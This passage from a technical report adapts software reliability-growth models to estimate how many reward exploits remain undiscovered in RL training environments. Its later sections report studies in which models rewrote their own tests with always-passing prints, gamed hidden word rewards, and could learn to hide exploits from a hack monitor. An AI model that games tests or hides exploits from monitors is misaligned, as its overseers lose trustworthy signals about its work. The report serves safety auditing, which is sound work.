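where $\bar t$ is the average exposure at which the finds occurred. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side of the second equation rises towards $T/2$. A finite estimate of $a$ therefore exists only if the average find came in the first half of the log, which is almost the same condition as for Jelinski–Moranda.

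### An example: 24 exploits, then 12

Suppose the first 100,000 rollouts in an environment reveal 24 distinct exploits, and the next 100,000 reveal 12 more. Let $q=e^{-100{,}000\,b}$ be the chance that a given exploit remains undiscovered after 100,000 rollouts. Under the model, the expected number of new exploits is $a(1-q)$ in the first interval and $aq(1-q)$ in the second. The second expression is $q$ times the first, so matching them to the observed counts gives $q=12/24=\tfrac12$. Then $a(1-\tfrac12)=24$, so $a=48$.

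The fitted pool had 48 exploits, and the builder has found 36 of them. The per-exploit rate is $\ln 2/100{,}000$, or about 1 in 144,000 rollouts, as in the earlier illustration, so the next 100,000 rollouts should reveal 6 of the remaining 12.

With two equal intervals and counts $n_1$ and $n_2$, the algebra gives three short formulas:

$$a=\frac{n_1^2}{n_1-n_2},\qquad \text{remaining}=\frac{n_2^2}{n_1-n_2},\qquad \text{next interval}=\frac{n_2^2}{n_1}.$$

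$n_1-n_2$ appears in the denominator of the first two formulas but not the third. The table applies the formulas to other ways the same 36 finds could have been distributed.

| First 100,000 | Second 100,000 | Estimated pool | Remaining | Expected in next 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 9 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 24 | 12 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| 21 | 15 | 73.5 | 37.5 | 10.7 |
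| 19 | 17 | 180.5 | 144.5 | 15.2 |
| 18 | 18 | No finite estimate | No finite estimate | 18 |

Equal counts give no finite estimate because 36 finds have not made new ones any rarer, as would happen if the pool were far too large for 36 removals to matter. A pool of 10,000 can't be distinguished from a pool of a million using these data. If the second count is larger than the first, the formula gives a negative pool, and no Goel–Okumoto curve can fit because these curves never get steeper. The builder then needs a different explanation, such as a more capable policy or newly added tasks.

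### How uncertain the residual count is

The estimate of 12 remaining exploits depends entirely on how the 36 finds were split, and chance alone could have moved several of them from one interval to the other. In the Goel–Okumoto model, once the total is known, each find falls in the second interval independently with probability

$$p=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The observed share is 12 out of 36, or one third. An exact 95 percent binomial interval for $p$ runs from 0.186 to 0.510. At the lower end, $q=p/(1-p)$ is 0.228, so the pool size $a=36/(1-q^2)$ is about 38. The upper end is above one half, the value $p$ takes when discoveries are not slowing. The interval for $a$ therefore runs from about 38 to infinity, and the interval for the number remaining runs from about 2 to infinity.

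If the discovery rate were constant, 12 or fewer of the 36 finds would fall in the second half about 3 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that discoveries have slowed, but it puts no upper limit on the number of exploits left. The limit is also very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If one more exploit had turned up in the first half instead of the second, making the counts 25 and 11, the upper end for $a$ would have been about 256.

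The forecast for the next 100,000 rollouts varies much less. The same range of splits gives an expected count between about 1.5 and 18, where 18 corresponds to no slowing. A very large pool does not make this number large, because each exploit must then be very hard to find to fit the data. The actual count would also vary by chance. Even if the expected count were known to be exactly 6, anything from 2 to 11 would be unsurprising.

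Littlewood and Sofer explain the contrast with a graph of failure rate against the number of faults fixed. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the graph is a straight line that starts at the initial failure rate and reaches zero at $N$. The data usually cover only the left part of the line, so they determine the initial failure rate fairly well. To estimate $N$, the analyst has to extend the line to the axis, and a small error in the slope changes the estimate greatly.

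More finds make the estimate of the pool more precise, if the counts stay in the same proportion. With 4 exploits in the first period and 2 in the second, the estimated pool is 8, but a constant discovery rate would put at least 4 of the 6 finds in the first period about a third of the time. With 240 and then 120, the estimated pool is 480 and the interval narrows to roughly 430 to 590. A single environment is unlikely to yield close to 360 distinct exploits. A builder could pool many environments to reach that total, but would then have to assume that they share the same per-exploit discovery rate.

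The choice of model also affects the estimate, though less than the noise does. Fitted to the same counts of 24 and 12, the Jelinski–Moranda model gives a most likely total of 44 exploits, compared with 48 under Goel–Okumoto, which leaves 8 to be found instead of 12. But under Jelinski–Moranda, a total of 48 is 93 percent as likely as 44, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either total. Two counts also can't show whether the Goel–Okumoto curve has the right shape, because the model has two parameters and can fit both counts exactly. Checking the shape requires more intervals or the individual find times.

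### What happened with real software faults

Finkelstein and colleagues applied their method to the software failure data that Musa had published. One record closely resembles the example above, with 36 faults found and an estimated total of 47. Their 95 percent interval for the total runs from 36 to infinity, while another method, based on an approximation for large $N$, gives 38 to 122. Finkelstein and colleagues prove that their intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated if the model is right, but the approximation has no such guarantee.

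The table shows six of the records. The second column gives the average time at which testers found a fault, as a share of the test period.

| Faults found | Average find time | Estimated total | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.40 | 47 | 36 to infinity |
| 38 | 0.20 | 38 | 38 to 45 |
| 54 | 0.26 | 55 | 54 to 71 |
| 192 | 0.51 | Infinite | 450 to infinity |
| 375 | 0.49 | 2,535 | 814 to infinity |
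| 831 | 0.45 | 1,758 | 1,327 to 2,929 |

How precisely the total can be estimated depends more on whether discovery has slowed than on how many faults have been found. The interval is narrow with 38 faults because most of them appeared early and few followed, but it has no upper limit with 375 because testers were still finding them at a nearly steady rate. If the model holds, a builder with 30 exploits and a long quiet period afterwards can estimate the total more precisely than one with 300 exploits and a curve that is still almost straight.

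The narrow interval for 38 faults should not inspire much confidence, however, because it allows for chance but not for a mistaken model. Littlewood and Sofer followed what appears to be the same record, Musa's System 3, one failure at a time. From the 25th failure to the 38th, the estimate of $N$ always equalled the number of faults already found. Each estimate therefore implied that no faults remained, yet another failure followed every one made before the 38th.

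They found that predictions were too optimistic in nearly every data set they analysed, and attributed this to the assumption of equal rates. If testers tend to find the easy faults first, later progress will be slower than the early finds suggest. To address the estimation problem, they used the initial failure rate in place of $N$ as a parameter, and averaged over all plausible values instead of choosing the single best one. Predictions improved on every data set they tried, but were usually still optimistic.

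Estimates can also swing widely as more failures are logged. Spreij fitted the Jelinski–Moranda model to failures from a project at the Dutch Aerospace Laboratory. The estimated total number of faults was 123 after 10 failures, 16 after 14, 111 after 20 and 39 after 30. After the 14th failure, the one-sided 70 percent upper confidence bound on the total was 18, and the 95 percent bound was 60. The program then failed at least 26 more times. A builder who stopped auditing because of the estimate after 14 failures would have missed most of the faults.

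Such swings can occur even when the model is correct. When only a small part of a large pool has been removed, successive gaps have nearly the same distribution, so later gaps are about as likely to be shorter than earlier ones as longer. Spreij shows that early in the testing of a large system, about half of all estimates will be infinite even if every assumption holds.

In the US Naval Tactical Data System, developers found 26 errors, testers found another 5, and users found 3 more, for a total of 34. Liu and colleagues report that a fit to the first 26 gives $N$ as 31.2, or about 5 errors remaining, when at least 8 actually remained. They found no solution for the first 31, but the published gaps between errors comfortably satisfy Spreij's condition, and solving the equation directly gives about 31.4. That estimate would have suggested that the testers had found almost every error, but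 users soon found three more.

A better estimation method may not solve this. *Estimating the number of faults in a software program* (1987), a Bell Labs memorandum, compared maximum likelihood with two alternatives, one of them Bayesian. It suggested that failed or biased estimates are inherent in the exponential model, but could not prove this.

### Patches that fail, open new flaws or close several exploits

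Both models assume that each patch removes exactly one exploit. Real patches can remove more or less than that, and the effect on the forecast depends on which happens.

A patch that simply fails leaves a known exploit open. The discovery curve does not change, because it already includes that exploit, and the residual count omits it, because that count covers only undiscovered exploits. In the example, if a fifth of the 36 patches had failed, about 7 known exploits would still be open in addition to the estimated 12 undiscovered ones.

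A patch that opens a new flaw adds to the pool, and one that closes several exploits takes more than one out. Let $B$ be the average net number of exploits that leave the pool for each find. It is 1 if every patch works perfectly, 0.8 if one patch in five opens a new exploit, and 1.5 if every second patch closes an additional exploit that nobody had found. If an environment starts with $N$ exploits, the expected number in the pool falls at the rate $B\phi$ instead of $\phi$, and adding up the finds gives

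$$m(t)=\frac{N}{B}\,\bigl(1-e^{-B\phi t}\bigr).$$

This is a Goel–Okumoto curve with $a=N/B$ and $b=B\phi$. Pai describes a similar constant, the fault reduction factor, in Musa's model. Since the curve has the same shape for any positive $B$, we cannot estimate $B$ from the discovery times. The fitted $a$ is the expected total number of finds, which equals the number of exploits only if $B$ is 1.

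In the example, the model predicts 12 more finds for any value of $B$. If $B$ is 0.8, the environment now has about 9.6 undiscovered exploits, and patching will create the other 2.4. If $B$ is 1.5, it has 18, and patches aimed at other exploits will remove 6 of them. Imperfect patching with a constant $B$ therefore does little harm to a forecast of future finds, but it can make the residual count too high or too low.

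Equal counts could also mean that patches are introducing new exploits. If every patch opens one new exploit on average, $B$ is zero, the pool never shrinks, and discoveries continue at a constant rate. An enormous pool would produce the same curve, but more auditing would gradually reduce it. If patches keep refilling the pool, the builder needs better patches. This is a realistic worry for training environments, because Zarov and colleagues often saw the policy move to another route after they had closed one.

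Some models drop the assumption that each find leads to exactly one removal. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* lists one by Lipow in which the intensity is $\phi\,(N-\sum_{j<i} N_j)$, where $N_j$ can be read as the number of errors removed at the $j$-th step. It also describes a debugging model in which reliability changes only when the program is upgraded, and an upgrade can raise or lower it. These models require a record of what each patch did, in addition to the find times.

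That record is hard to reconstruct later. Littlewood and Sofer suspected that some unusually short gaps in Musa's data came from poor fixes, but concluded that only the person collecting the data could have identified them, from the circumstances of each failure. A builder can keep the record by replaying the original exploit and a few close variants against every patch, and noting whether later finds depend on something the patch introduced. The replays show how many known exploits are still open, and the notes give a rough estimate of how often patching adds to the pool. Neither includes exploits that a patch closed before anyone found them, so the builder may still underestimate $B$.

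## Musa's models and exploits of unequal difficulty

The Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models assume that every exploit is equally easy to find. John Musa of Bell Laboratories developed one model that shares this assumption, and he and Kazuhira Okumoto developed another that does not. When fitted to the same discoveries, Musa's two models give similar forecasts for the next 100,000 rollouts but very different ones for the next million. As before, the calculations with exploit counts are illustrations, not published results.

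### The basic execution-time model

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the basic model by two parameters. One is $\lambda_0$, the failure intensity when testing starts, and the other is $\nu_0$, the number of failures expected in unlimited testing. For exploits, the expected number found and the discovery intensity after exposure $t$ are

$$m(t)=\nu_0\left(1-e^{-\lambda_0 t/\nu_0}\right),\qquad \lambda(t)=\lambda_0\,e^{-\lambda_0 t/\nu_0}.$$

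Substituting $a$ for $\nu_0$ and $b$ for $\lambda_0/\nu_0$ turns this into the Goel–Okumoto model. The earlier fit to 24 finds followed by 12 therefore applies here too, with $\nu_0=48$ and $\lambda_0$ about 33 finds per 100,000 rollouts.

Musa's version differs in where its parameters come from. As Pai explains, Musa splits the per-fault rate into two factors, how often the program could run from start to finish in a unit of time and the average number of failures that each remaining fault causes per run. If we treat a rollout as one run, the second factor is the chance that a rollout uses a particular undiscovered exploit. Musa and Ackerman think the basic model's main advantage is that its parameters are linked to other properties of the software and its development. Engineers can estimate these parameters before testing starts, from an earlier release or similar programs. A builder could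 do the same from finished environments if a similarly capable policy had tested those environments.

In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, testers have seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. The model estimates a total of 105, with 95 percent limits of 101 and 115. The limits are narrow because the failure intensity has fallen from about 13 per hour to less than one, but like the earlier intervals, they account only for random variation. Musa and Ackerman also advise applying the method only to fairly large components, for example one with 5,000 lines of code and five faults per thousand lines, or 25 faults in total. Many environments may have fewer exploits than that.

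### The logarithmic model

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed the alternative. It assumes that some faults cause failures more readily than others, and that later corrections improve the program less than earlier ones. For exploits, the intensity falls exponentially with the number found:

$$\lambda=\lambda_0\,e^{-\theta m}.$$

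If $\theta$ is 0.04, each find lowers the intensity by about 4 percent of its current value, whereas in the basic model every find lowers it by the same amount. Since the intensity is the rate at which $m$ grows, we have $dm/dt=\lambda_0e^{-\theta m}$. Multiplying both sides by $e^{\theta m}$ and integrating from the start of testing gives $(e^{\theta m}-1)/\theta=\lambda_0t$, and therefore

$$m(t)=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta t),\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\theta t}.$$

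The logarithm has no upper limit, so the model has no finite total of exploits and cannot estimate how many remain. It can still forecast how many will be found in a given amount of testing.

Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model when a program's operational profile, meaning its inputs and how often each occurs, is highly uneven. Training rollouts probably have such a profile, since a policy tends to repeat strategies that have earned reward and rarely tries others.

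To fit the model to the running example, measure exposure in units of 100,000 rollouts, so that $m(1)=24$ and $m(2)=36$. Let $x=\lambda_0\theta$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{\ln(1+2x)}{\ln(1+x)}=\frac{3}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad (1+2x)^2=(1+x)^3.$$

For positive $x$ this simplifies to $x^2=x+1$, whose solution is about 1.618. Then $1/\theta=24/\ln 2.618$, or about 24.9, and $\lambda_0$ is about 40 finds per 100,000 rollouts.

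| | Basic (Goel–Okumoto) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Finds in the first and second 100,000 rollouts | 24 and 12 | 24 and 12 |
| Intensity after 200,000 rollouts, per 100,000 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Expected finds in the next 100,000 | 6 | 8 |
| Expected total after 1 million rollouts | 48 | 71 |
| Expected total after 10 million rollouts | 48 | 127 |
| Further rollouts until the intensity falls to 1 per 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 2.2 million |

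Both curves pass exactly through the two counts, so the counts give no reason to prefer either model. But a builder who intended to audit until the rate fell to one new exploit per 100,000 rollouts would plan seven times as much testing under the logarithmic model as under the other.

One more interval would not settle which model is right. The basic model predicts 6 finds, but even if it is right, 8 or more will turn up about a quarter of the time. By 500,000 rollouts, the basic model predicts 10.5 further finds and the logarithmic model predicts 19. A builder who chose the logarithmic model after 15 or more further finds, and the basic model otherwise, would still be wrong between 11 and 15 percent of the time. These error rates assume that the fitted parameters are exactly right, which they are not. With 27 finds followed by 9, the logarithmic model would predict a total of 59 after a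 million rollouts instead of 71, and with 21 followed by 15 it would predict 94.

### When some exploits are easier than others

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, challenged the assumption that all faults contribute equally to a program's failure rate. The paper proposed an alternative model in which earlier fixes have a greater effect than later ones, because the faults that contribute most tend to cause failures first.

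Suppose an environment has ten easy exploits, each of which turns up once in 10,000 rollouts on average, and ten hard ones that each turn up once in a million. After 50,000 rollouts, testers will probably have found all the easy exploits, but only about 0.5 hard ones on average. The discovery intensity will have fallen by 98 percent, although nearly half of the exploits remain undiscovered.

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, gives a general form for such cases. Each exploit $i$ has its own constant rate $\phi_i$, and the exploits turn up independently of one another. The expected number found and the intensity are then

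$$m(t)=\sum_i\left(1-e^{-\phi_i t}\right),\qquad \lambda(t)=\sum_i\phi_i\,e^{-\phi_i t}.$$

The name refers to the discovery times, which are exponentially distributed and then put in order. If all the rates are equal, this is the Jelinski–Moranda model.

The formula also shows why early data provide little information about rare exploits. When $\phi_i t$ is small, an exploit adds about $\phi_i t$ to the expected count, so a group of rare exploits adds a nearly straight line whose slope is the sum of their rates. In the first 200,000 rollouts, ten exploits that each turn up once in a million rollouts would produce 1.8 finds on average, and a hundred that each turn up once in ten million would produce 2.0. No one could distinguish the two groups from a discovery curve of that length, although the second has ten times as many exploits.

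Pooling environments makes unequal rates more likely, because some environments would be easier to exploit than others even if all the exploits within each one were equally easy to find. Miller shows that the sum of models of this kind is another model of the same kind, so a pooled curve can still follow the general form when a single Goel–Okumoto curve is wrong.

A constant rate for each flaw is a reasonable assumption if a fixed, small share of inputs triggers the flaw and testers choose inputs independently. Miller warns that the assumption can fail when inputs change nonrandomly over time or have a "memory". A policy in training has both problems, because its earlier rewards determine what it tries next.

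### How many exploits the same counts allow

Littlewood's model needs some way to describe the unknown rates. Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, set out the usual choice, which is to draw each fault's rate from a gamma distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. With shape $\alpha$ and a second parameter $\beta$ measured in units of exposure, the intensity after $n$ finds among $N$ exploits is

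$$\lambda(t)=\frac{\alpha\,(N-n)}{\beta+t}.$$

Here the intensity falls even between finds, whereas in the Jelinski–Moranda model it stays constant until the next find. It falls because the longer the remaining exploits go undiscovered, the more likely they are to be hard to find, although no individual exploit has become harder.

A smaller $\alpha$ means more unequal rates. The expected curve is $m(t)=N\,[1-(1+t/\beta)^{-\alpha}]$, and different values of $\alpha$ can fit the counts of 24 and 12 exactly.

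| Model | Estimated pool | Remaining | Expected in next 100,000 | Expected total after 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto, equal rates | 48 | 12 | 6 | 48 |
| Littlewood, $\alpha=1$ | 72 | 36 | 7.2 | 60 |
| Littlewood, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | 97 | 61 | 7.5 | 64 |
| Logarithmic | No finite total | No finite total | 8.1 | 71 |

The forecasts for the next interval differ by about two finds, but the estimates of the residual count range from 12 to infinity. A builder can use the forecast for the next interval without knowing how much the exploits vary in difficulty, but needs to know that before relying on the residual count.

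The discovery times usually cannot supply this information. Barendregt and van Pul show that the likelihood for Littlewood's model can have more than one peak, so a fitting program may stop at the wrong one. One method they tried, improving a rough first estimate by a single step, gave disappointing results, especially for software with few faults. They also describe earlier researchers who simplified the problem by fixing the shape at 1. In the example, this amounts to choosing a pool of 72.

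Miller shows that the models in the table belong to one family. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow large in proportion, Littlewood's model approaches Jelinski–Moranda, and a version with a random number of faults approaches Goel–Okumoto. As $\alpha$ approaches zero and the pool of faults grows to match, the limit is the logarithmic model, so there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models when testing has covered only a limited period. The logarithmic model may even fit data from a finite pool better than the model that generated them. A good logarithmic fit is therefore not evidence that an environment has endless exploits, and a good Goel–Okumoto fit is weak evidence that it has few.

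Repeated experiments can measure the rates directly. Miller describes work by Nagel in which each program went through 50 debugging runs, starting from the same faults every time. When Nagel ranked the faults from easiest to hardest, each one's rate was roughly a fixed fraction of the previous one's. Migneault, at a NASA laboratory, successfully used this geometric pattern to predict when unseen bugs would appear. In IBM data, the number of faults at each rate was instead proportional to an inverse power of the rate.

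A geometric pattern of rates produces a nearly logarithmic discovery curve, which is why Miller expects Musa and Okumoto's model to often work well. In the running example, a $\theta$ of 0.04 means that the rates fall by about 4 percent from one exploit to the next and halve every 17 exploits. Each doubling of the total exposure would eventually yield about 17 more exploits. Nobody appears to have measured whether reward exploits follow this pattern.

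A cruder approach is to sort faults into two groups. In *Nonhomogeneous software error detection rate model*, Yamada, Narihisa and Ohtera (1986) assumed that 90 percent of errors were easy to detect and 10 percent were hard. They fitted the model to 26 failures that Goel and Okumoto had analysed, apparently the development errors from the Naval Tactical Data System. They estimated that the hard errors were about six times harder to detect than the easy ones, and that there were 36 errors in total, leaving 10 to find. Eight were found later, so this estimate was closer than the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of about 5, but the improvement depends partly on the 90 percent figure, which they chose in advance.

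### S-shaped curves

In all the models so far, expected intensity falls from the start, as it must if rates are constant and exploits are found independently. Some discovery curves are instead S-shaped, starting slowly, steepening and then levelling off. Chance can produce this shape in a small record, but in a large one it means that at least one of these assumptions has failed.

Yamada, Ohba and Osaki (1983), in *S-Shaped Reliability Growth Modeling for Software Error Detection*, introduced a model for such data. The version known as the delayed S-shaped model has the curve

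$$m(t)=a\left[1-(1+bt)\,e^{-bt}\right].$$

The delayed S-shaped model's intensity, $ab^2t\,e^{-bt}$, starts at zero and peaks at $t=1/b$. Dividing the intensity by the expected number of exploits remaining gives a per-exploit rate of $b^2t/(1+bt)$, which rises from zero towards $b$.

The usual explanation for the rising rate is that testers learn. *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huang, Kuo and Lyu, 2007) describes testers becoming familiar with the tools and the environment until their skill stops improving, but notes that this learning may not happen within a single development cycle. But the model originally described the delay between detecting a fault and isolating its cause. If detection and isolation each take an exponentially distributed time with the same rate $b$, the count of isolated faults follows the model's curve even without learning.

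An S-shaped exploit curve could arise in either way, or from plotting finds against calendar days while testing was speeding up. If the curve is still S-shaped when the builder plots first rewarded rollouts against exposure measured in rollouts, the policy or the auditor most likely became better at finding exploits.

Huang and colleagues check for a trend with the Laplace test before fitting a model. The test compares the average discovery time with the midpoint of the record, and a negative score means that discoveries have slowed. For two equal intervals with $n_1$ and $n_2$ discoveries, the score is $(n_2-n_1)/\sqrt{n_1+n_2}$, which is −2 in the running example. In a database application with 328 faults, the score stayed between −2 and 2 for about the first three quarters of testing, then became clearly negative. A model in which discoveries slow from the start would have been a poor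 choice for most of that project.

The delayed S-shaped curve also fits the counts of 24 and 12 exactly, with an estimated pool of only 39 exploits, 3 of them still unfound. Its intensity peaks after about 48,000 rollouts, well inside the first interval, so the two counts are not enough to tell whether the peak occurred. Smaller intervals would help, because this model predicts about 4 finds in the first 25,000 rollouts and Goel–Okumoto predicts about 8. A builder who adopted the S-shaped model would also be assuming that the tester's improvement levels off, and this assumption makes the estimate of remaining exploits so small.

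### A worst-case bound when rates are constant

In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) avoid choosing a distribution of rates. They ask which rate would do the most harm, rather than estimating how hard the remaining faults are to find.

Consider one exploit with a constant rate $\phi$. The chance that it is still undiscovered after exposure $t$ is $e^{-\phi t}$, so on average it contributes $\phi e^{-\phi t}$ to the discovery intensity. If $\phi$ is large, testers have probably found it already. If $\phi$ is tiny, it will seldom turn up. The derivative with respect to $\phi$ is $(1-\phi t)e^{-\phi t}$, which is zero at $\phi=1/t$, so the largest possible contribution is $1/(et)$. For $N$ exploits,

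$$\lambda(t)\le\frac{N}{et},$$

where $N$ is the number present at the start and $e$ is about 2.718.

With $N=48$ and $t=2$, the bound is 8.8 finds per 100,000 rollouts, compared with 8.3 in the Goel–Okumoto fit. The two are close because the fitted rate, 1 in 144,000 rollouts, is near the worst possible rate, 1 in 200,000. The logarithmic fit gives 9.5, which can exceed the bound because the logarithmic model does not limit the pool to 48.

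The bound applies to the average over many possible histories, and a particular environment can exceed it. If all 48 exploits had the worst rate, an average of 17.7 would survive to this point, and the intensity would have a standard deviation of about 1.7. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives a formula that puts the standard deviation at 1.3, but the formula understates the variation in how many exploits survive.

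The 2002 paper extends the argument to a further period of use. After exposure $T$, the chance that a given exploit has escaped so far and then turns up during a further exposure $u$ is at most

$$\frac{u}{T+u}\left(\frac{T}{T+u}\right)^{T/u}.$$

For the next 100,000 rollouts in the example, this is $4/27$ per exploit, or at most 7.1 expected finds from a pool of 48.

A builder may also want enough testing to guarantee a 90 percent chance that a later run of 100,000 rollouts reveals nothing new. For 48 exploits with the worst possible rates, this takes about 17 million rollouts. The Goel–Okumoto fit gives a figure of only 780,000. The logarithmic fit gives about 24 million, more than the worst case for 48 exploits, because it predicts that far more than 48 would turn up in that much testing.

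The bound is therefore only as reliable as the value of $N$. Taking 48 from the Goel–Okumoto fit is inconsistent, because that fit assumes equal rates and the bound is meant to avoid that assumption. Using the 72 exploits from the first Littlewood fit raises the bound from 8.8 to 13.2. Bishop and Bloomfield intend $N$ to come from a separate estimate made before testing, which a builder might base on similar environments. They show that if the estimate is uncertain, using its average value is conservative. Pai notes that the bound becomes invalid once testers have found more faults than estimated.

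Slow detection also weakens the bound. If an exploit earns reward $d$ times on average before someone recognises and patches it, Bishop and Bloomfield's correction replaces $t$ with $t/d$. The corrected bound limits how often rollouts use unpatched exploits, including repeat uses. In the example, with $d=3$, the bound is about 26 uses per 100,000 rollouts.

Some knowledge of the rates would allow a tighter bound. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research in which the logarithms of fault rates roughly followed a bell curve, and derive a less pessimistic bound from it. Both bounds require each exploit's rate to stay constant, which is doubtful when the policy searching for exploits is itself being trained.

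## How a learning policy changes the discovery rate

Every model so far except the delayed S-shaped model assumes that each undiscovered exploit has a constant chance of being found. A policy with frozen weights would nearly meet that assumption, but a policy in training does not, because each update changes what it tries and what it can do.

### The parts of the discovery rate

Let $U(t)$ be the set of exploits that remain undiscovered after exposure $t$. The observed discovery intensity is

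$$\lambda(t)=\sum_{i\in U(t)}\phi_i(t)\,d_i(t).$$

Here $\phi_i(t)$ is the chance that a rollout at time $t$ earns reward through exploit $i$, and $d_i(t)$ is the chance that the builder detects that use. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, $\phi_i$ is the same constant for every exploit and the builder detects every use.

The first term is a product of three factors, $\phi_i=w_i\,a_i\,s_i$. Here $w_i$ is the share of rollouts that run on tasks containing the exploit, $a_i$ is the chance that the policy attempts it on such a task, and $s_i$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose 2 percent of rollouts run on tasks whose repositories still contain the original fix, the policy searches the history in 5 percent of those rollouts, 40 percent of the searches succeed, and the detector flags half of the successes. The builder would wait about 5,000 rollouts on average to find this exploit. Doubling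 any one of the four numbers would halve the wait, so the builder could not tell from the discovery time alone which one had changed.

An exploit adds nothing to the sum if any of its factors is zero. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) makes a similar point about fuzzing, the automatic generation of test inputs by a program called a fuzzer. Statistical estimates from fuzzing cover only the vulnerabilities that the fuzzer can trigger and the detector can recognise. For example, a fuzzer that cannot generate low-battery events will never find a flaw in an Android app that appears only when the battery is low. A residual count has the same limits, but training can enable the policy to trigger exploits that it previously could not.

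### Skill and reach

As a policy gets better at carrying out exploits, $s_i$ rises. The discovery curve climbs more steeply than a constant-rate model predicts, and later levels off more sharply because the pool of undiscovered exploits empties faster.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) saw skill change separately from willingness to try. They gave two small language models write access to the function that tested their code. Many rollouts rewrote the tests from the first training step, but most of these attempts failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. After about step 10, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. The flaw was present throughout and attempts were common at the start, so the first obstacle was a low $s_i$.

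Greater skill at the intended task can lower the discovery rate. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them legitimately and never returned to rewriting the tests. An exploit adds less reward when a policy can already earn it by solving the task, so $a_i$ may stay low and the curve may flatten even though the exploit is still available.

Some exploits are out of reach until the policy acquires the necessary skill, and discovering them can then turn the curve upwards after it has levelled off. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked three abilities that developed before a model began to hack persistently. The model's ability to judge whether its own work was correct passed a set threshold at about step 27, its recognition of what the grader rewarded at about step 47, and its reasoning about the exploit at about step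 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164, so a discovery curve that ended at step 100 would have given little warning of it.

A rare exploit can be hard to distinguish from one that is out of reach. In one experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16 percent of stories before training and in 47.7 percent after 100 steps. Someone who read 100 of the initial stories would have had an 85 percent chance of not seeing the word.

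### Exploration and task mix

As a policy settles on one strategy, it tries others less often. This lowers $a_i$ for the exploits it has not yet found and flattens the curve, just as a shrinking pool of exploits would. Many training methods compare each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts on the same task. Once nearly all of them use the same exploit, their rewards are almost equal and the update does little to favour anything else. In Prime Intellect's runs, the variation in hidden reward within a group peaked when the rewarded word appeared in roughly half of the outputs, then fell back to zero.

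Developers can partly counteract this narrowing. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large training run in which developers monitored entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. When entropy fell too low, they changed the limits on which tokens could influence an update, to bring entropy back to its normal range.

A change in the task mix alters $w_i$ and can make the discovery curve flatter or steeper. In the earlier example, there are 48 exploits with a constant rate, and the first 100,000 rollouts reveal 24 of them. Suppose half of the next 100,000 rollouts go to new tasks that contain no exploits. This second batch would reveal about 7 exploits instead of 12, and a Goel–Okumoto fit to the counts of 24 and 7 would give an estimate of about 3 remaining exploits, when there were actually 17. Sending more rollouts to exploitable tasks would make the curve steeper.

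The order of tasks can matter even when the tasks themselves stay the same. *SimHack* reports that hacking became dominant earlier when easy tasks came first than under many other orders, possibly because the hard tasks then came together late in training, where honest solutions were too rare to compete with hacking. Counting rollouts separately for each environment corrects for shifts between environments, but not for changes in the mix or order of tasks within one.

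### Patches and detection

A patch removes one exploit's contribution to the discovery rate, as in growth models, but it can also change the rates of the others. The discovery curve may be flat while one exploit dominates, then steepen after a patch sends the policy to other routes. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, describes a similar "saw-tooth" pattern in software failure rates, which can arise when fixes introduce faults or usage of the program changes.

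A new instruction can even make an exploit more common. Prime Intellect gave a model a hidden reward for using the word "silver" and told it not to write about metals or metallic colours. Hacking began to rise sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction.

A better detector raises $d_i$ and makes the curve steeper for a while, as it catches exploits that the policy was already using. If the policy learns to hide its exploits, $d_i$ falls and the curve flattens. *SimHack* warns that including a hack monitor in the reward can teach models to hide their exploits. Detection can also become easier during training without any change to the detector. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the share of a fixed set of hack candidates for which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the output was wrong rose from 11 percent at step 40 to 74 percent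 at step 200. A monitor that read this reasoning would probably catch more hacks late in training even if the policy's hacking rate stayed the same.

### Three explanations for the same finds

These causes can produce the same discovery curve in very different environments. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for the running example, in which the first 100,000 rollouts reveal 24 exploits and the next 100,000 reveal 12.

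| | Constant rate | Falling exploration | New exploits within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits at the start | 48 | 96 | 108, of which 60 are out of reach |
| Found in the first 100,000 rollouts | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Found in the second 100,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Undiscovered after 200,000 | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Expected in the next 100,000 | 6 | 6.5 | 36 |

With a constant rate, testers find half of the remaining exploits in each interval. This is the Goel–Okumoto fit from earlier.

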